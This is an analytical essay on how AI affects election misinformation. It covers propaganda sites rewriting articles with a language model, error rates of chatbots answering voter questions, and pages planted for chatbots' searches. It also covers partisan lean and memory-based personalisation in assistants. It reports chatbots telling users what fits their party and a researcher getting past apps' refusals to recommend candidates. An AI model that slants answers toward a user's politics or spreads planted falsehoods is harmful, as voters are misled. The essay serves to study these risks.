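Before language models, producing propaganda took a lot of people. Russia's operation during the 2016 US election employed about 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about 2.5 per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* recounts that once good text generators became available, many people worried that propagandists could mass-produce text cheaply. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) adds that checking a claim now takes far more resources than generating one, and reports experts' fear of "synthetic consensus", in which generated posts make an opinion look more widely shared than it is.

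Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, think these worries are overblown. They argue that more supply leads to more spread only if people want more misinformation than they can find, or if little of it is available, and neither seems true to them. False stories are free and plentiful, most go unnoticed, and a small group of very active users consumes most of the rest. Everyone else could find the same stories, so this group differs in how much it wants them.

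The two sides disagree about whether new falsehoods mostly displace true posts or only replace older falsehoods. Suppose partisans read 100 posts a day, and 30 of the 1,000 posts available to them are false. If they read at random, they see an average of three false posts a day. If AI triples the number of false posts to 90, the total grows to 1,060 and they see about 8.5 a day. But if they read three false posts a day because that is all they want, they will still read three, and the new falsehoods will only replace old ones.

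Simon and colleagues also cite an estimate that, because people read so little misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance between the two. This argument is good for the general public but weaker for rumour networks, where a small number of people do most of the sharing and may welcome new material.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted flood of AI misinformation had no large effect on the 2024 elections. They identify attention as the main bottleneck, but allow that AI content could matter more on subjects that little else has been written about. The registration deadline for a small local election might be one such subject.

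### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, which became obvious when the model's notes about its instructions appeared in the published text. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump.

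Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used this switch to measure what AI changed, based on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months before the switch. They used those months as the baseline because output had dropped sharply just before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators could now take a story from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant, instead of depending on a few sites whose stories were already slanted.

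To measure persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 US adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main point. The AI-assisted ones did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators may have changed other things too, such as their staff, but it seems clear that they produced more articles without losing quality.

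That confirms the supply side's premise but not its conclusion, because Wack and colleagues didn't measure how many people read or shared the articles. If the site's audience stayed the same size, 2.4 times as many articles would just have meant fewer readers for each.

The site's influence also seems to have come from a small part of its output. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, which Wack and colleagues describe as carefully crafted. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. The thousands of routine articles probably mainly made the site look like a real newspaper. This easily produced text helped a few falsehoods by making their source look respectable rather than by flooding people's feeds, and it didn't require anyone to read more.

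### Falsehoods that fit their audience better

Another supply-side expectation is that AI will tailor falsehoods to their audience. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this with 1,200 people in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. Campaigns often have many accounts post the same message word for word, which readers may recognise as coordinated. Dash and colleagues took such messages from two real campaigns, one claiming the 2020 election was stolen and one about Covid-19, and had ChatGPT reword them.

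Compared with a control group, people who saw the reworded messages thought that more of the public agreed with the false story. People who saw identical copies showed no clear change. However, the difference between reworded and identical messages could easily be due to chance, as it could for most other outcomes. Identical copies made people less willing to share, and reworded messages did not seem to, but the direct comparison was again inconclusive.

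Rewording affected Republicans more than Democrats, both in their belief in the exact claims and in perceived agreement. Dash and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and both stories already appealed more to Republicans. If the result holds up, AI rewording mostly raises the growth factor in the party that already liked the claim, which would make homophily matter more.

### Supply and attention before the 2026 midterms

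In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) searched the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 US candidates and found significantly more detectable AI content in 2025 than in 2023, often without disclosure. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents, which might mean production costs had been holding some campaigns back. Most of this content may not be false.

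Reaching people still costs money, since making a video more cheaply doesn't lower the price of airtime. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns spent almost nothing on such ads in the previous election cycle. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a figure of nearly $80 million for broadcasting AI ads on television alone.

Propagandists without an audience have the same problem. In autumn 2026, AI-made clips on X showed Robert De Niro, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two Democratic members of Congress's intelligence committees blamed Russia for a campaign against candidates. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the operators used bots to inflate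 view counts. The operators could make as many clips as they liked, but apparently too few people were watching. The inflated counts may also have been meant to attract real viewers by making the clips look popular.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes another operation, reported by OpenAI, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can improve the quality of a falsehood but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. In this case, the text was good enough to get the stories into outlets that readers presumably already trusted.

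On balance, the evidence favours Simon, Altay and Mercier on volume. Falsehoods have become much cheaper to produce, but most AI images in the Canadian election reached few people, and campaigns and propagandists still spent money or effort on getting attention. Their case is weaker where AI helps a falsehood get into a trusted outlet, or where the extra attempts occasionally produce one that spreads widely among partisans. Nobody has measured whether heavy sharers of rumours now pass on more falsehoods in total than they did before AI.

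The argument about attention also assumes that a falsehood has to compete with other posts in a crowded feed, but an assistant's answer doesn't have to compete for the user's attention because the user asked for it.

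## One assistant giving many users the same false answer

An assistant can give thousands of people the same false registration date even if none of them would think of reposting it.

The assistant and its users form a star, a network in which every tie connects the centre to one outer point. If 1,200 residents ask about the deadline, the star has 1,200 ties. A celebrity's post that 1,200 people reshare directly spreads in the same shape, but the celebrity's followers can see one another's replies, and each resharer passes the post to their own followers. The 1,200 chats are separate, and the claim spreads beyond a user only if that user tells somebody.

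### What followers have and users lack

A rumour has to appeal to the people who pass it on, but an assistant's error doesn't, so the two routes favour different kinds of falsehood. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a study in which Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice tested six chatbots on election conspiracy theories, with encouraging results. An assistant may well reject some of the colourful stories that partisans like to spread, yet give users a wrong deadline that few people would bother to post about.

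People who ask an assistant when registration closes are also much more likely to need the answer than Dana's followers are. Most of those followers have probably registered already, so a false deadline does them no harm.

A user who gets a claim from an assistant can't see whether friends have shared it. That should make the claim less persuasive, unless people trust the assistant enough not to need their friends' approval. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher quoted in the Washington Post investigation *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), thinks many do: people "will claim something's true because they Googled it, or a chatbot told them."

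Users who compare notes can also end up too confident. Suppose two friends check the deadline in two unrelated sources, each of which is wrong one time in ten. The chance that both sources are wrong is one in 100. If the friends instead ask an assistant that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on one question in ten, the chance that both get a wrong answer is still one in ten. They will probably take their agreement on October 19 as confirmation, although it gives them no extra evidence that the date is right.

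In a private chat, disclaimers and links are the nearest substitutes for a bystander's objection. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots usually included a warning or pointed to a state website, but often below a long, partly wrong answer. In *AI and Elections* (2026), the States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions and reported that these tools directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time.

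### How a shared error arises

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Anthropic explains that Claude has such a cutoff and won't automatically know about later events. If a state moved its registration deadline from October 19 to October 5 after the cutoff, the model would have learned only the old date and could give it to every user who asked. Gaps in the training data can have a similar effect, because a model may have seen almost nothing about a small local election and still produce a plausible date for it.

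The usual remedy is to let the assistant search the web. Anthropic tested whether more than 600 election prompts would trigger a search, but a search helps only if it finds the right page and the model uses it properly.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test of how much evidence affects chatbots' accuracy. The researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and asked them to pick the correct rating from its six. Relying on their training alone, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.17. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, while Google's struggled to find useful pages. When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best set-up scored 0.90, up from 0.27.

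The researchers concluded that the models' main limitation was access to the right information, not reasoning. But the jump to 0.90 probably overstates what better searching could achieve, because the models had to predict PolitiFact's rating, and a summary of PolitiFact's own article must often nearly reveal it.

Search can also introduce new errors. Schaul and Duncan traced one to myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT cited it and repeated the mistake. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised and told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." He corrected the page.

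An assistant doesn't always give every user the same wrong answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, and facts can vary along with the wording. Suppose 1,000 people ask each of 100 questions, and 14% of the 100,000 answers are wrong. That error rate could mean that the assistant gets 14 questions wrong every time, so 1,000 people receive each false claim. It could also mean that the assistant gets each question wrong for 140 people, who don't all receive the same wrong answer. The States United Democracy Center found that answers to common voter questions were inconsistent, so many real errors may fall between these two cases.

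### Pages planted for chatbots to find

An assistant's search gives propagandists an opportunity, because a false page that the assistant relies on could affect the answer for everyone who asks, even if nobody shares the page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that researchers who study foreign influence have worried about this since chatbots became popular.

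American campaign strategists have noticed the same opportunity and are publishing more material in formats that chatbots tend to pick up, such as bullet points (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bot Mutiny uses the term "generative engine optimization" for writing content so that chatbots will repeat it.

NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. In one case, pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

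On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to be right from the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately and reach the correct conclusion. NPR also compared how often each tool failed to challenge the story at all, and chatbots did better on this measure than a page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the results themselves, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and that such queries were rare.

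The chatbots still cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, found in a working paper that AI tools give false information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. NPR's results for Claude are consistent with this, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. But those sources may not have caused the failures, because a lack of good pages could have led Claude both to cite bad ones and to get the answer wrong.

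If Wack is right, NPR's test may understate how effective planting can be, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories. A planted page should work best before any reliable source has covered its subject. State registration deadlines are a poor target because every state publishes its own. A rumour about a candidate for county office would work better.

### How often assistants were wrong in 2026

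Tests before the 2026 midterms found error rates from about one answer in 20 to more than one in three. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found answers about who can vote, when, where and how to be accurate about 92 to 95% of the time.

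These results may be closer than they look. If an answer contains ten facts and each has a 96% chance of being right, all ten will be right 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Researchers would therefore report a 4% error rate if they checked single facts, but 34% if they counted every answer with at least one error.

Some tests also count omissions. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed whether answers were complete and up to date.

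A test in October, commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, came closest to measuring harm. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products. On the logistics of voting, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter into mistakes such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

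When the questions were in Spanish, 32% of the voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through an API, the interface for software developers, so some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is reasonable in principle, since the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that consumer chatbots differ substantially from the models behind an API. According to Bot Mutiny, the non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. That answers the objection directly, but the comparison was internal. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

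The Washington Post set a harder task, asking six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysing more than 3,000 of them. 48% of the guides didn't name a congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all guides. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually left the district out.

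Some guides listed elections that didn't exist. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed Wyoming's treasurer as a candidate for the US Senate. Other information was out of date. Google AI Mode listed Steny Hoyer, a Maryland congressman, as facing a challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January.

Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Schaul and Duncan note that these partnerships had not prevented significant errors. Google said AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data, and Microsoft was looking into the results. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond, and Perplexity declined to comment.

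### Whether different assistants make the same mistake

If every assistant gave the same wrong date, a second opinion from another assistant would be useless, and the whole public would in effect belong to one star. The October error rates limit how many errors two assistants can share. If Claude and ChatGPT answered the same 100 voting questions, Claude would get about 33 wrong and ChatGPT ten. Even if Claude also got those ten wrong, ChatGPT would not share Claude's other 23 errors, about 70% of Claude's total.

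Claude could still be wrong on all ten of the questions ChatGPT got wrong, or on none of them. If the two assistants' mistakes were unrelated, it would be wrong on about three. They could also both get a question wrong but give different dates. Identical errors are more likely when assistants use the same web page. Schaul and Duncan found that one of the sites chatbots cited most was theballotbrief.com, which AI tools largely produce. A mistake there could appear in several assistants' answers.

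A user who doubts an answer should often benefit from asking a different assistant, but much less if both assistants cite the same page.

### How many people ask

The number of people who could get a false answer is uncertain too. In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, the figure was 40%.

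Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked about current use of chatbots for one particular election. The other survey, as Schaul and Duncan describe it, covered people who had used AI to look up election information, which could include questions about an earlier election and perhaps the AI summaries at the top of search results. According to a figure cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 65% of Americans see such summaries at least sometimes.

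Other surveys fit this explanation. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics, so about 44% do at least occasionally. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters surveyed in May expected to seek political information from chatbots.

In records of actual chats, politics makes up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found a higher share, 5 to 18% of queries, in data from Grok and ChatGPT. The 0.5% figure is compatible with Pew's 8%, which counts people rather than chats. Someone who has 200 chats, one of them about the election, is counted in Pew's 8%, although only 0.5% of that person's chats are political.

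The relevant group is smaller for a false deadline. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of that 8% had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. That is 3.2% of all adults, or about 8.6 million people if the US has 270 million adults. If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 510,000 people would get such an answer. This estimate is rough because people may ask several questions and the October test covered only closely fought races.

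Those 510,000 people would not all believe the same false thing. In a state with 3% of the country's adults, about 260,000 people would ask about voting logistics. If a third of them used the same assistant, half of that third asked about the registration deadline, and the assistant always answered October 19, about 43,000 people would get that date. A shared error about a national matter, or one that also appeared in search summaries, could reach far more.

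### How many people a seeded claim reaches

Each person who gets the wrong date from the assistant and believes it is a seed, someone who has the claim before anyone passes it on. Suppose there are S seeds, and each holder passes the claim to R new people on average. Everyone who ends up with the claim is either a seed or got it from another holder. If T is the total, then T holders have passed it to R × T people, so

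T = S + RT, which gives T = S / (1 − R).

This works only if R is below 1. The last column follows from the same formula, because S / T is 1 − R.

| R | Total from one seed | Total from 100,000 seeds | Share who got it from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 125,000 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 667,000 | 15% |

Dana's post had an R of 0.85 when the two parties mixed evenly. Among followers, a claim with that R reaches about seven people per seed and dies out. The date without the dig at the other party might have an R of only 0.2, but from 100,000 seeds it would still reach 125,000 people. Partisans would need 18,750 separate posts with an R of 0.85 to reach as many.

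Homophily can still affect R once users start talking, but at an R of 0.2, four-fifths of the holders never depended on anyone's friends.

The formula assumes that holders don't run out of new people to tell. They would never run out with one seed, but they may with 100,000. If R is 0.85 and the claim spreads at random in a population of ten million, the standard formula for the final size of an epidemic gives about 561,000 holders, not 667,000. In a population of one million, it gives about 306,000.

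It also assumes that someone who heard the date from an assistant repeats it as readily as someone who heard it from a friend. The assistant's user may be less likely to repeat it, because they only wanted to know when to register, whereas Dana wanted to tell people something. If seeds pass the claim to 0.2 people on average, and everyone after them to 0.85, the total from 100,000 seeds is 100,000 × (1 + 0.2 / 0.15), or about 233,000. If half of the users checked the date or didn't believe it, the number of seeds and the total would both halve.

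### An outside source plus word of mouth

The formula treats all seeds as if they had the claim at the start, but an assistant keeps answering for weeks. Marketing researchers have a model for that. In 1969, Frank Bass described how a new product spreads when people learn of it both from the mass media and from those who already have it. Fibich and Golan, in *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers*, set out the model and its assumptions. With a for the rate of outside influence and b for the strength of word of mouth, the number of holders n in a population of M grows at the rate

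(M − n) × (a + b × n / M).

The first factor is the number of people who don't yet believe the claim. The second is each person's chance of coming to believe it, which rises as more people around them believe it.

Suppose a is 0.01 per week, so that 1% of those who don't yet believe the false date get it from the assistant each week, and b is 0.2. Under Bass's solution, 25% of the population believes it after ten weeks. That share would be 9.5% without word of mouth, and zero without the assistant, because nobody would have the claim to pass on.

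In Bass's model people never stop influencing others, so everyone eventually holds the claim as long as a is above zero. That assumption fits purchases of a durable product, such as a refrigerator, better than it fits a rumour. Fibich has also studied a version in which holders eventually stop influencing others. If they talk about the date for 4.25 weeks on average, then R is 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85 while nearly everyone is still new to the claim, and the seeding formula applies again.

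Bass assumed that people are all alike and equally likely to influence one another. Fibich and Golan prove that, where everyone can influence everyone, a product spreads more slowly if people differ only in how strongly the outside source affects them, or only in how strongly other people do. If they differ in both ways, it can spread faster or slower. Van den Bulte and Joshi studied a population of two groups, "influentials" who respond to the outside source and "imitators" who learn only from other people. This is closer to the situation with AI, where 8% of adults ask a chatbot about the election, by Pew's count, and the other 92% could get its errors only from someone else or from an AI summary in a search.

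## Whether users and answers divide by party

An assistant that gives everyone the same wrong date misleads both Republicans and Democrats. But the two parties' supporters may use different assistants, or get different answers from the same one. False beliefs could then divide by party, as the 2012 rumours did, even if the people who hold them have no ties to one another.

Three mechanisms could cause this:

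1. partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties choose different assistants;
2. lean, in which a model's answers favour one side whoever asks;
3. personalisation, in which an assistant adapts its answers to what it knows of the user.

Sorting and lean have to occur together to split the parties. Suppose people ask whether Democratic officials are hiding an extension of the registration deadline. Assistant A wrongly confirms this to 30% of those who ask, and assistant B to 10%. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats use A, and the rest use B, then 22% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats get the false claim. The gap between the parties is the sorting gap multiplied by the gap between the assistants:

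(0.6 − 0.4) × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04, or 4 points.

If supporters of both parties use the same assistants at the same rates, or if every assistant makes the claim equally often, both groups get the claim equally often. Personalisation can create a difference even then, because a single assistant can give each party's supporters different answers.

### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

The clearest sign that users divide by party comes from X, where people publicly ask AI bots whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Because both bots were on X, the general politics of X's users can't explain the difference.

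When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so people who trusted different bots would have formed opposite beliefs about it.

Many of these posts are hard to rate, which makes that less alarming. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

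Much of the disagreement between the bots also involved verdicts between true and false. If every matching rating was a plain "true" or "false", the bots agreed on 52.6 / (52.6 + 13.6) = 79% of the posts where both took a side. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found similar agreement when a Perplexity model judged posts on which Grok had given a verdict in early 2026. Where the Perplexity model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

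Renault and colleagues found that both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, so Grok was not simply telling its more Republican users what they might like to hear. The two groups of users may have ended up with different mistakes, but each group's mistakes didn't necessarily favour its own party.

### How far X users represent everyone else

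Tagging a bot in public is an unusual way to use AI. Fact-checks made up only 7.6% of interactions with the two bots, and not all of them were sincere. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify 47,899 requests to Grok, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot just to mock the person who posted.

Grok and Perplexity also have far fewer users than ChatGPT. The table combines a February 2026 survey of US adults from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) with a March survey by Ipsos (2026).

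| Assistant | Ever use it (Pew) | Used it in the past week (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Perplexity | – | 2% |

Pew's figures in the table add up to 113%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses at least 2.3 of them (113 / 49). Someone who uses two assistants with opposite leans could pick up false claims against both parties, like user F, who linked the two camps in the small example of the 2012 method.

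Overall use barely differs by party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same Pew survey, puts it at 49% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats, counting independents who lean towards either party. The economists Bloom and Makridis found a party gap in AI use, but it disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation. Attitudes to AI as a source of voting advice are similar too. In a Verasight poll, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, a gap too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000.

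These totals could hide party differences in which chatbots people use, and there is much less data on that. The market research firm EMI Research Solutions (2025) found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. But the figure for all respondents ranged from 36% to 71% depending on which survey panel they were recruited from, so recruitment alone could easily have produced the five-point gap. EMI gives no party figures for Grok, the chatbot for which we would most expect a partisan gap.

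A five-point sorting gap, if real, would have little effect. Even if one assistant gave a false claim to 50% of those who asked and the other gave it to nobody, the share who received it would differ by only 2.5 points between the parties.

Users may sort more by party, since Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of the companies are diverging. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, even after its public dispute with the Trump administration. But people's opinions of a company may not determine which product they use. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examines card payments by 174 million US consumers. Only 20% to 45% of an AI provider's paying customers stayed for a year, and switching rose around major model releases.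 Those customers seem to follow quality and price more than brand loyalty, but they make up only about 2.9% of consumers.

### Reactions to a named bot

Even if everyone got the same answer from the same assistant, Republicans and Democrats might not believe it equally. Suppose Grok wrongly confirms the date October 19 to 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats. If 60% of the Republicans and 40% of the Democrats trust it, 600 Republicans and 400 Democrats end up with the wrong date.

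Renault and colleagues tested reactions to AI fact-checks in an experiment with 1,592 US participants. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' reactions split by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found, by contrast, that a chatbot reduced people's trust in false headlines equally well whether or not they thought it shared their politics. Grok may be a special case, because many people already have strong opinions about Elon Musk, whose company makes it. The study also found that wrong or inconclusive fact-checks changed people's trust in news, so a mistaken answer can mislead them.

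### Forcing models to choose a candidate

The starkest evidence of lean comes from Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. On October 21, 2026, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to pick one person and not to hedge. Both models could search the web. Convovo asked about each race three times, and 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, counted the answers from its public data:

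| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

The headline figures, 97% Democratic for GPT and 92% Republican for Grok, leave out refusals and other candidates. With those included, GPT picked the Democrat in 75% of all 1,437 answers and Grok picked the Republican in 66%.

A forced choice shows which way a model leans but not how strongly. If a model scored every Democrat at 51 out of 100 and every Republican at 49, it would pick the Democrat every time, though its ordinary answers might look almost neutral. Still, the lean persisted where most local voters favoured the other party. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

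OpenAI replied that the test used the API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which is "designed to be objective by default". Both companies' consumer apps did refuse to answer the question. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched the earlier results. So OpenAI is right that ordinary users who ask for a candidate will usually get a refusal, but the lean doesn't seem confined to the API.

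This preference may have different causes in the two models. In a follow-up with 30 races, Parikh turned off web search and told the models the candidates' names. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined the other five races. Grok refused in 27 races and picked a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. 林 reports the same contrast in the full set of 479 races, where Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. But this version added the candidates' names and parties as well as removing search, and seeing them may have made Grok more likely to refuse. Grok's requests also included about 1,240 tokens (small pieces of text) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read.

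If searching does cause Grok's lean, it could also lead to partisan mistakes. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. An error on a partisan site is more likely than an error in a county's list of polling places to hurt the other side. However, Convovo measured recommendations, which can rest entirely on true statements.

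### Lean on ordinary political questions

The difference between Grok and its competitors is smaller in other tests. The Decoder describes one in which Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave purely left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides in the other 57%.

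Users notice the general tilt. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. This suggests that lean can cause some sorting of users by party, but the effect can't be very strong so far, since Republicans use chatbots about as much as Democrats do.

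The most popular assistant, ChatGPT, may even lean against the party whose members use it more. Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, and in EMI's data they use ChatGPT slightly more, but OpenAI's model picked Democrats. If its false claims had the same lean, Republicans would get slightly more false claims against their own party.

Users should divide more sharply by party when a company markets an assistant on its politics. The right-wing platform Gab, for example, offers a model called Arya. Brookings warns that chatbots' past liberal skew makes them more likely to split along ideological lines. An openly partisan assistant could have both a user base drawn mostly from one party and answers with a strong political lean, but it would need many more users to have much effect on the whole electorate.

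### One assistant, different answers

ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations, so someone who has spent months asking it about Republican fundraising might get a different answer about a Senate race than someone who has asked about abortion rights marches. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton University, tested this on 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine between October 31 and November 3, 2026.

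Participants told the researchers their politics and installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The researchers didn't share this political information with ChatGPT, so it could only infer participants' politics from past chats. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, voting advice and local election news. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

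The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary when nothing has changed. Suppose a Democrat's two answers with memory score −1 and −0.5, and the two without it score 0 and +0.5. Answers with the same setting differ by 0.5 points. The four pairs that match an answer with memory to one without it differ by 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1 points, or 1 on average. Memory therefore adds 0.5 points to the usual variation.

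In the real data, that extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the user's own party.

This effect is small. Suppose that, without memory, the scores of answers to Republicans and Democrats follow the same bell curve, and that memory moves each group's answers 0.10 standard deviations towards its own party. A random answer to a Republican would then be more pro-Republican than a random answer to a Democrat 56% of the time, compared with 50% without personalisation.

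Some individual answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such an endorsement, both with memory on. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

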